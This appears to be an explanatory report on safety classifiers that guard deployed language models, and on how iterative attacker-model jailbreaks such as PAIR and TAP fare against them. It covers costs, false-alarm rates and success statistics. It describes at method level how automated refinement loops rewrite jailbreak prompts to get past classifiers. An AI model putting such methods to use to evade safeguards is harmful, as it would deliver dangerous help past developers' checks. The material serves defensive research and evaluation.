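# Attacker models against AI deployments guarded by safety classifiers

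## What a guarded deployment is and how a refinement attack works

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can provide enough information about chemistry, biology and computing to help someone who intends harm. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get an answer anyway. Such a prompt, or the technique behind it, is called a jailbreak. Several developers have responded by adding safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a request or an answer and label it as allowed or blocked. A model served with separate safety classifiers is called a guarded deployment.

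Since 2023, researchers have shown that one language model can write jailbreak prompts against another, read each reply and try again with a revised prompt. How far people can rely on safety classifiers depends partly on how well this works against a guarded deployment and on whether the classifiers' verdicts help the attacker.

### One request, from prompt to reply

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic arrangement of a guarded chatbot, in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the model's answer. When a user asks, for example, how to purify some chemical, the input classifier reads the prompt first. If it flags the prompt, meaning it decides to block it, the user gets no answer. Otherwise the model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the output classifier updates its score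 at every token. Once the score crosses a set threshold, the answer stops. The system cannot take back text that the user has already seen, so the researchers trained the output classifier to predict from the opening of an answer whether the whole answer would be harmful.

How these parts are connected matters as much as the parts themselves. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack a prototype, one report seemed to show a complete break. The output classifier had correctly raised its flag, but an implementation error let up to 128 more tokens through afterward.

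A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the reply in context, in batches of tokens, as the model produces it. They also split the check into two stages to save compute. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones (about a tenth of the traffic in one version) to a more compute-intensive classifier, so a flag at the first stage leads to a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

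Some designs prevent any part of an answer from reaching the user before the safety check finishes. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts the model and the check at the same time, holds the model's output in a buffer, and releases it only if the check clears the prompt. The user therefore waits for the slower of the two processes.

Some deployments respond to a flag with a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes this as the default. If a user turns it off, the conversation pauses instead. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* that Claude Fable 5 refused some of the prompts independent testers sent and that others went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

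### Two conditions at once

Refusal training changes the model itself, so the same system interprets a request and determines whether to answer it. A prompt that distorts the interpretation can therefore distort the refusal too. A classifier is a separate system with one narrow task, and its developer can retrain it without changing the model. Sharma and colleagues tested a model with and without classifiers on jailbreak attempts they had kept out of training. The model alone refused 14% of them, and the model with classifiers refused over 95%. The test set was prepared in advance, so these figures measure resistance to attacks that do not adapt.

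Developers combine refusal training with other safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity.

For the attacker, the addition changes the problem. Against refusal training alone it is enough to find a prompt that the model answers. Against a guarded deployment the exchange must also get past the classifiers. Yin and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a search for the prompt Q that maximises

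Pr[ DEF(Q) = Pass and JUDGE(R) = True ],

where DEF is the defence's verdict, R is the model's reply, and JUDGE records whether the reply is in fact harmful. Their defence reads only the prompt. Where a classifier also reads the output, passing means that the answer gets through as well.

The probability that a prompt passes the classifier and draws a harmful answer is the chance that it passes multiplied by the chance of a harmful answer given that it has passed. If a fifth of an attacker's prompts pass, and three in ten of those draw a harmful answer, then 6% succeed. Disguising a request can raise the first chance while lowering the second. A plain request is easy for the model to answer but also easy for a classifier to flag. A heavily disguised one may pass, but the model may then lose track of the question, or put so much effort into handling the disguise that it answers badly.

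Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure that second kind of failure. Judging whether a weapons recipe is any good takes an expert, and a model's undefended answer is seldom available for comparison. So they made models treat harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, as forbidden. Then they applied jailbreaks and counted correct answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

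tax = (accuracy without the jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it.

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses when jailbroken. A model that scores 90% normally and 45% when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%. Jailbroken accuracy is measured only over the questions the model answered, which separates jailbreaks that often fail to get an answer from those that make the answers worse. Some techniques barely reduce accuracy, but those that rewrite the prompt heavily, including the two automated methods described below, reduce it by up to 92% in mathematics.

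Those models were from 2024. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the tax shrinks as models improve, from an average of 33.1% for Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for its much stronger Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort. If that trend holds, a disguise that passes the classifiers will spoil the answer less often, and defenders will have to rely more on the classifiers themselves.

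### The refinement loop

The automated attack at issue here is the refinement loop. It involves three roles. An attacker model writes prompts, the target is the system under attack, and a judge, usually another model, scores how far each attempt succeeded. The loop has four steps:

1. The attacker model proposes a prompt meant to obtain a particular harmful answer.
2. The target receives the prompt and returns a reply.
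3. The judge scores the prompt and reply together.
4. If the score falls short, the prompt, reply and score go back to the attacker model, which writes a revised prompt.

The cycle repeats until the judge records a success or the attempts run out. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure as PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker model keeps the whole history of its failures and can learn from them, while the target receives each candidate prompt in a fresh conversation. Chao and colleagues ran 30 searches in parallel for each harmful request, with at most three rounds in each. This caps the attack at 90 queries and favours trying many openings over refining one.

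Later the same year, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) turned PAIR's single line of revisions into a branching tree in *Tree of Attacks*. At each step, their method, TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), writes several variants, discards those that an evaluator model rates as unlikely to work, sends the rest to the target, and carries only the best forward. The survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) treats this cycle of attack, evaluation and adaptation as the common framework of a family of later attacks.

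The scoring step deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Chao and colleagues compared six candidate judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 exchanges. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 88% of the time but labeled 16% of the harmless exchanges as jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier with a false-alarm rate of 7%, even though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. A false alarm stops the attack loop before it has produced a jailbreak, while a miss makes the loop continue when it could have stopped.

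A guarded deployment changes the second step. The attacker model may get only a notice that a classifier has blocked the exchange, rather than the refusal or answer that the model alone would return. This notice gives it much less information to use in a revision.

### Access, budgets and what a success rate counts

PAIR and TAP need only black-box access. As Yin and colleagues define it, the attacker can submit any text and observe the final outcome, but cannot inspect the model's weights, its internal states or the workings of the classifiers. Anyone with an account on a commercial service ordinarily has this access. Methods that read a model's weights use more information but don't always need fewer queries. The one that Chao and colleagues used for comparison took about 256,000 queries per harmful request.

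The query budget is the number of queries an attacker can send, which depends partly on patience and partly on money. Anthropic bills users for some requests that its classifiers block before any output appears, including those in biology, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals met rather than successful attempts. An attack that fails 89 times and succeeds on the ninetieth try scores the same as one that succeeds on the first. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a request counts only if every repeated attempt succeeds. This is useful for judging whether a jailbreak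 is reliable enough to use again.

Reuse also separates a universal jailbreak from a narrow one. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out detailed, specific answers. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific request. The distinction matters because someone without training who is attempting a long technical process needs help at many steps and cannot check the answers. PAIR runs a new search for each request, so a high success rate for it may consist entirely of narrow jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak may take a great deal of effort to find, but then almost none to use on each question.

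The effect of the budget is easiest to see in an idealised case. Suppose that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.5%, the defence stops 199 attempts in 200, so an attacker who tries once almost always fails. Under these assumptions, the chance of at least one success is 39% after a hundred attempts, passes one half at the 139th, and reaches 99% after a thousand.

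Real attempts are not independent, most obviously because of the classifier. A fixed classifier normally returns the same verdict on the same text, so repeating a blocked prompt gains nothing. Changing the prompt helps less than one might expect, because an attacker model's revisions tend to resemble one another, and a classifier that flags one revision will probably flag similar ones.

Harmful requests also differ in how hard they are to unblock. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own chance of success and model how those chances vary with a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that set its shape. The table applies their formula to an invented case with the same 0.5% average as before (shape parameters 0.4 and 79.6), and adds an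 extreme case in which one request in 200 always succeeds and the others never do.

| Attempts per request | Every request at 0.5% | Chances vary, average 0.5% | One request in 200 always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 28% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 65% | 0.5% |

These three systems look the same in a single-attempt test. When the chance of success varies between requests, the simple formula overestimates the attacker's success over repeated attempts, because the easy requests succeed early and the hard ones keep failing. Learning has the opposite effect, because the formula assumes that the thousandth attempt is no better than the first, while a refinement loop is designed to improve later attempts. The formula therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the success of a real attack.

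The remedy is to measure at several budgets, which need not take a prohibitive number of attempts. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of under two percentage points. However, they modelled repeated sampling and not an attacker that learns.

Researchers often publish comparisons of attacks that had different budgets without noting the difference. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which one attack on the open model Llama 2 scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The first score came from the best of 392 sampled answers per request and the second from a single answer. If a request had a 1% chance of success per sample, 392 samples would yield at least one success about 98% of the time. They also sent a smaller Llama 2 model a set of harmful requests with no jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each at a high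 randomness setting, and reached 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, though that study used a different judge.

The ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that was weaker on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks by success rate therefore requires knowing the attempt budget.

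## How safety classifiers decide what to block

How much a larger attempt budget helps an attacker depends on how the deployment's classifiers decide what to block. A classifier scores each text, in effect estimating how likely it is to be harmful, and compares the score with a threshold. Developers control the threshold and the examples from which the classifier learns what counts as harmful. Both have changed a good deal since 2023.

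### Llama Guard and the labelled example

In 2023, developers who wanted to screen a chatbot mostly had to use tools built for moderating online comments. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta objected that these tools did not distinguish between a user asking for something and an AI system providing it. Each tool also enforced a fixed policy that its users could not change. The team instead took a small general-purpose language model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and trained it further solely to label conversations.

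Llama Guard's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the AI's, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories violated. The score is the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as its first token.

To build the dataset, the researchers took the opening human messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for an earlier study, had Llama models write a mixture of compliant and refusing replies, and asked Meta's in-house experts to label both the messages and the replies. This produced 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and they used three quarters of these for training. The dataset had 3,915 prompts on criminal planning but only 166 in the category that includes explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons.

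Llama Guard learned to judge a text against a list of harm categories in its input. To teach it this, the researchers took some harmful training examples, deleted the violated category from the list, and changed the correct label to "safe". A developer can therefore change the policy by editing the list.

Inan and colleagues compared classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance at every threshold, with 1 as a perfect score. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, and it either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. On prompts from Meta's own test set, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation tool 0.764. On OpenAI's test set, the OpenAI tool was slightly ahead, 0.856 to 0.847. Adding a few examples of each category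 to Llama Guard's input raised its score there to 0.872. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot that neither system had trained on, Llama Guard scored 0.626 and the OpenAI tool 0.588. Both classifiers did best on data labelled according to their own policies and worst on ordinary conversation.

Nobody in these tests was trying to get past the classifier. Inan and colleagues warned that Llama Guard might follow instructions planted in the text it was checking, because it is itself a language model. It missed 47% of real jailbreaks when used as a judge in the PAIR experiments, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

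### Turning written rules into training data

Expert labelling is slow, and every new danger or style of attack requires more of it. For Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues replaced most of this work with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that describe forbidden and permitted content. In the version aimed at chemical weapons, the forbidden rules cover obtaining, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted rules cover topics such as cooking, school experiments and batteries. They also cover serious crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as forging an identity document, because this classifier targets only chemical weapons and refusal training has to deal with other harmful requests.

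The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes a large number of requests that fall under each rule.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these requests, and another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Automated tools translate and paraphrase the examples and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, while keeping their meaning.
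4. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests, which contractors supplied, and train the classifiers on the whole set.

Each rewritten example keeps its label, so the classifier learns that a forbidden request is still forbidden when written in French or as a role-play. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without having experts label them by hand.

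The researchers found that training a classifier with examples generated from the rules for permitted content, rather than without them, improved its robustness to jailbreaks by over 40% at the same rate of false alarms on harmless requests. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry can stay at that rate only by requiring a higher score before it blocks anything, so it misses more attacks.

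The team had a language model generate new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones and added them to its prototype's training data. It dropped them from the later chemical-weapons version because the supposedly harmless examples this process produced were too close to the forbidden rules and blurred the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

### Checking an answer as it streams

The output classifier has to score an answer that the model has not finished, although its training labels apply to complete answers. Sharma and colleagues added a small layer that converts the classifier's internal state after each token into a probability, s_t, that the complete answer will be harmful. Training then compares the following quantity with the label at every token:

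p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 by three quarters of the way through training. At first each token's score has to match the label by itself, and by the end only the highest score so far counts. This matches what happens in use, because an answer that has been cut off cannot resume when a later token looks harmless. If four tokens scored 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the highest so far would run 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, and a threshold of 0.7 would stop the answer at the third token. Training does not use the maximum from the beginning because that would adjust the classifier on only one token at a time, which can make training unstable.

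A classifier can recognise a harmful answer but stop it too late. To measure how often this happens, researchers took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut each answer that the output classifier had blocked at the point where the stream would have stopped, then asked a language model whether the visible part was already harmful. The model judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of attempts. That figure depends on the model's judgment of partial answers, but it suggests that late stopping was a smaller problem than missed attacks.

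### What the first version stopped and what it cost

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that blocked the most jailbreaks within certain limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with chatbots.

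Researchers compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, all based on the same ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The rate without classifiers is so high partly because the researchers had discarded every prompt that failed against a model without refusal training. An answer counted as a success if it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answer, including at least two harmful ones, so it did not have to give complete instructions.

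A smaller comparison measured the contribution of each classifier, using a sample of prompts that human testers had written against the prototype. The model with refusal training alone gave a harmful answer to about 14% of these prompts. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The prototype did much worse, refusing about 44% of traffic.

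False alarms fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. On chemistry questions from WildChat, the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of requests that the model itself had not refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions on MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark, and 26% on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that some of the mistakes come from the classifier's lack of scientific knowledge.

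Screening every prompt with a capable classifier takes a lot of compute, even when almost all prompts are harmless. The classifiers raised compute use by 23.7%. The average exchange in the researchers' sample had a prompt of about 19,300 tokens and an answer of about 600, so about 97% of the text the classifiers processed was prompt.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The output classifier in the 2025 design also read the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that are recognisably harmful only alongside the prompt that produced them. In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found attacks that exploited this. The attacks made the model's answers worse. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult subset of GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The difference between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could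 find other methods with a lower jailbreak tax, meaning a smaller loss in the quality of the answers.

Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the user's message along with the model's reply and labels the reply while the model is still writing it. Llama Guard could already read the user's message when it labelled a reply, but only once the reply was complete. The exchange classifier needed no special training because the researchers had their existing input classifier continue reading into the answer. Human testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per thousand attempts as they had in the older design.

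The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the system it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts. Most of the later work in Constitutional Classifiers++ went into reducing that compute use.

### Screening cheaply before checking carefully

In the two-stage check, called a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time but does not block the answer. Cunningham and colleagues could therefore set the lightweight classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data. It also flagged many harmless exchanges, and the larger classifier cleared nearly all of them.

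OpenAI has used a similar arrangement, but its lightweight model checks whether an exchange concerns a sensitive subject such as biology at all, while Anthropic's screen checks for signs of an attack.

The average cost of a cascade per exchange is

cost = c₁ + e · c₂,

where c₁ is the cost of the lightweight check, c₂ the cost of the larger one, and e the share of exchanges that go on to the larger one. In the first version, the lightweight classifier was about a third of the size and cost of the larger one, and about 10% of traffic went on. If the larger check costs 1 unit, each exchange costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average. The lightweight check accounts for 77% of that, which agrees with the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending fewer exchanges to the larger classifier would therefore have saved little. The saving had to come from the check that every exchange goes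 through.

They made that check almost free with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. These ordinarily serve only to produce the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b),

where a_t stands for the activations at token t, w for the weights, b for a constant, and σ for a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimated this for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

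Training the probe raised the same difficulty as the streaming output classifier: the label describes the whole exchange, but the probe has to score each token. Consider two exchanges with the same innocent opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore gave each token's error a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates that part of the text:

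v_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ).

Here z_t is the probe's raw score, averaged over a window of 16 tokens so that one odd word cannot raise an alarm. The sum runs over all tokens in the exchange, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that look harmless receive almost no weight, so the probe can give the innocent opening a low score. A confident false alarm receives a large weight, which is appropriate when a single alarm can end the answer.

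On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, which did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason to use it for screening rather than refusals. The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes, and their scores agreed less than those of two separate classifiers did. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores therefore blocked more attacks than using either alone.

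Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, adds that activations should be harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. This is plausible, but the comparison on recorded attacks cannot confirm it, because nobody wrote those attacks to fool a probe.

In the final system, the probe screens every exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, a classifier built from Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system bases its verdict on a weighted combination of the two raw scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier). Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, alongside the live service but without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

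The paper compares four systems, with the compute cost of the older design set at 100:

| System | Relative compute cost | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a lightweight classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. All the refusal rates are low, but the final system's is slightly higher than those of the two systems before it. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop from the original system, using the 0.38% rate from the 2025 paper as the baseline. The drop is about a third when measured against the table's newer implementation of the same two-classifier design. Much of the improvement in refusals therefore seems to have come from retraining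 and recalibrating the classifiers, while the new architecture mainly reduced compute. The same summary puts the extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, which applied to a different model, because the percentage depends on how much compute the guarded model uses.

### A million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and the larger classifier again uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. Running that classifier on every exchange takes 1,000,000 units. Screening first with a lightweight classifier that uses a third as much compute, and passing 10% of exchanges to the larger one, takes about 433,000. Screening with a probe that uses almost no compute, and passing on 5.5%, takes about 55,000, or one eighteenth of the original. Cunningham and colleagues also attribute a threefold saving to using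 a newer model for the larger classifier. Combined with the probe, this would reduce compute by a factor of about 55, more than the factor of 40 they report, possibly because suspicious exchanges are longer than average.

The same service would flag 0.05% of its exchanges, or 500 a day. Suppose that 10 of the million are truly harmful. Even if the system catches all 10, the precision is

10 / 500 = 2%.

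At least 490 of the 500 flags are false alarms, and the precision is even lower if the system misses some of the harmful exchanges.

This happens even though the classifier is very accurate. It wrongly flags only 490 of 999,990 harmless exchanges, or about one in 2,000, and a flagged exchange is 2,000 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even this small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are harmful exchanges to catch. For half the flags to be correct, the system could raise at most 10 false alarms a day, about one per 100,000 harmless exchanges, even if it caught all 10 harmful ones.

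The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the number of harmful exchanges, which is unknown and changes during an attack. If someone ran a single PAIR search against this service and the classifier flagged all 90 queries, there would be 590 flags, and up to 100 of them, or 17%, would be correct. A single flag is therefore weak evidence about a user's intentions, though it means more when it is one of many from the same source. A developer who closed accounts after one flag would mostly be punishing innocent people. It makes sense instead to limit the harm from each false alarm, for example by sending the request to a less capable model.

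### The safety margin

A developer can also decide to accept many more false alarms, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying system with Mythos, Anthropic's more restricted model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that, at launch, certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one AI model on another's outputs) went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate work would also be rerouted.

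Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who disguises a harmful request only well enough to make it look doubtful still fails. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

After a temporary suspension of the model, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish:

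| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), writing exploits | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
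| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from some false alarms |

Most of the safety margin lies in the low-risk category, and some extends into benign use. A request to fix a known flaw should pass, but the classifier may block it if the surrounding text resembles something more dangerous.

Text alone is not always enough to judge requests in the high-risk category. A professional hired by a bank to test its defences and a criminal attacking the same bank may send identical requests. They differ in who they are and whether they have permission, which the text cannot establish. No amount of training data would separate the two, so Anthropic blocks both until it can better restrict access to people it knows are legitimate.

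Defenders need to find software vulnerabilities to fix them, so Anthropic aims to block only "high-uplift" cases, where other widely available models could not easily find the flaw. This boundary moves as those models improve, and a rule that was sensible at launch may be needlessly strict a few months later.

A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but more harmful requests will then pass. Training the classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately can reduce false alarms without letting through as many harmful requests. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5's biology classifier.

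### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains why. The company's tests indicated that the model could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon, and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A very broad classifier let the company release the model immediately to people in other fields.

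Precision is difficult in biology because beneficial and dangerous work often involve the same steps. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic expects capable attackers to exploit this overlap by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

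Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail, consulting internal and external experts. It then generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The approach follows from the earlier finding that detailed rules about permitted uses make a classifier more robust at a given rate of false alarms.

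In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks to another model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology should now usually get an answer from Fable 5, and clinicians should get more help with their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

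The 85% reduction measures the benefit to ordinary users. The announcement has no matching figure for harmful requests, such as the share of known jailbreaks that the old and new classifiers each blocked. If the new classifier is better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, attackers gained nothing from the change. If part of the reduction came from giving up some of the safety margin, a disguised harmful request now has a slightly better chance of passing, and only tests against attackers who adapt could show how much better.

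## How attacker models have fared against guarded targets

Researchers began running refinement loops against guarded models soon after Llama Guard came out. In some experiments the classifier barely slows the attacker, while in others a similar attack fails completely. Classifier quality explains part of the difference, and the attacker model, query budget and judge explain much of the rest.

### TAP and PAIR behind the first Llama Guard

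In an early test, Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP and PAIR against nine chat models, then again with Llama Guard protecting each one. A later version of their 2023 paper added models released up to May 2024. Llama Guard worked as an exchange classifier, and when it labelled an exchange unsafe, the attacker model received a fixed apology instead of the answer.

The test set contained 50 harmful requests. Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, wrote the attack prompts. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for eight of the nine models, with the average number of queries per request in brackets.

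| Target | TAP, no classifier | TAP, Llama Guard | PAIR, no classifier | PAIR, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 98% (11.8) | 100% (13.1) | 94% (14.7) | 72% (11.2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% (66.4) | 0% (60.3) | 0% (60.0) | 4% (15.7) |
| GPT-4 | 90% (28.8) | 84% (27.2) | 60% (39.6) | 39% (14.0) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% (22.5) | 80% (33.9) | 44% (47.1) | 22% (15.3) |
| GPT-4o | 94% (16.2) | 96% (50.0) | 78% (40.3) | 76% (40.1) |
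| PaLM 2 | 98% (16.2) | 78% (28.1) | 86% (27.6) | 48% (12.7) |
| Gemini Pro | 96% (12.4) | 90% (15.0) | 81% (11.3) | 68% (11.7) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% (116.2) | 44% (107.9) | 24% (55.0) | 48% (50.8) |

Llama Guard lowered TAP's average success rate across these eight models only slightly, from 78% to 71.5%, and raised its queries per request from 36 to 42. PAIR's success rate fell more, from 58% to 47%.

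A likely reason is that Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks, including 47% of those in the PAIR experiments. If each jailbreak of the underlying model has that chance of passing, an attacker needs 1/0.47, or about 2.1, jailbreaks on average to get one past the classifier. That is a small increase for a loop that can send dozens of prompts per request. The increase is clearest with GPT-4o, where TAP still succeeded on almost every request but needed 50 queries on average, up from 16 without the classifier.

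The figures are noisy, though. Each of the 50 requests is two percentage points, so TAP's drop against GPT-4 amounts to three requests. PAIR's success against Claude 3 Opus doubled, from 24% to 48%, after the researchers added the classifier. Llama Guard can only withhold answers, so it did not make Opus easier to jailbreak. Either the two runs differed by chance, or the blocks happened to lead the attacker model to more successful prompts. PAIR's query counts are odd too. They fell from 37 to 21 on average even though more of its searches failed, and a failed search should use its whole budget.

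The judge is another source of error, since GPT-4 labels some harmless exchanges as jailbreaks. With a classifier in place, the loop stops at the first exchange that GPT-4 labels a jailbreak and Llama Guard labels safe. That exchange may contain a harmful answer that Llama Guard missed, or it may be harmless and mislabeled by GPT-4. The loop counts both as successes, so the success rates against targets guarded by Llama Guard probably overstate how many harmful answers got through. Mehrotra and colleagues also read replies by hand, which gave similar results for the models without a classifier.

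### One forbidden subject, judged by people

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) relied on people to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Defenders had the narrow task of stopping a model from helping anyone build a bomb while leaving its other abilities intact. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if it contained accurate technical detail that was not already in the prompt, and enough of it for a middle-school student to build a lethal device.

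The researchers read the answers themselves instead of using an automated judge, and at least two of them had to agree on borderline cases. If a benchmark uses a program to decide which answers are harmful, a defender can install that program as the classifier, block every answer it marks as harmful, and get a perfect score without making the deployment any safer. The researchers considered keeping the judge separate and restricting access to it, but nobody has worked out how best to limit or track that access. An attacker may also fool an automated judge.

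Reading answers is slow, so they read only a sample. They counted words typical of dangerous answers, discarded answers with very few or suspiciously many of these words, and sampled from the rest. This may have missed some harmful answers, and they describe some of their success rates as lower bounds.

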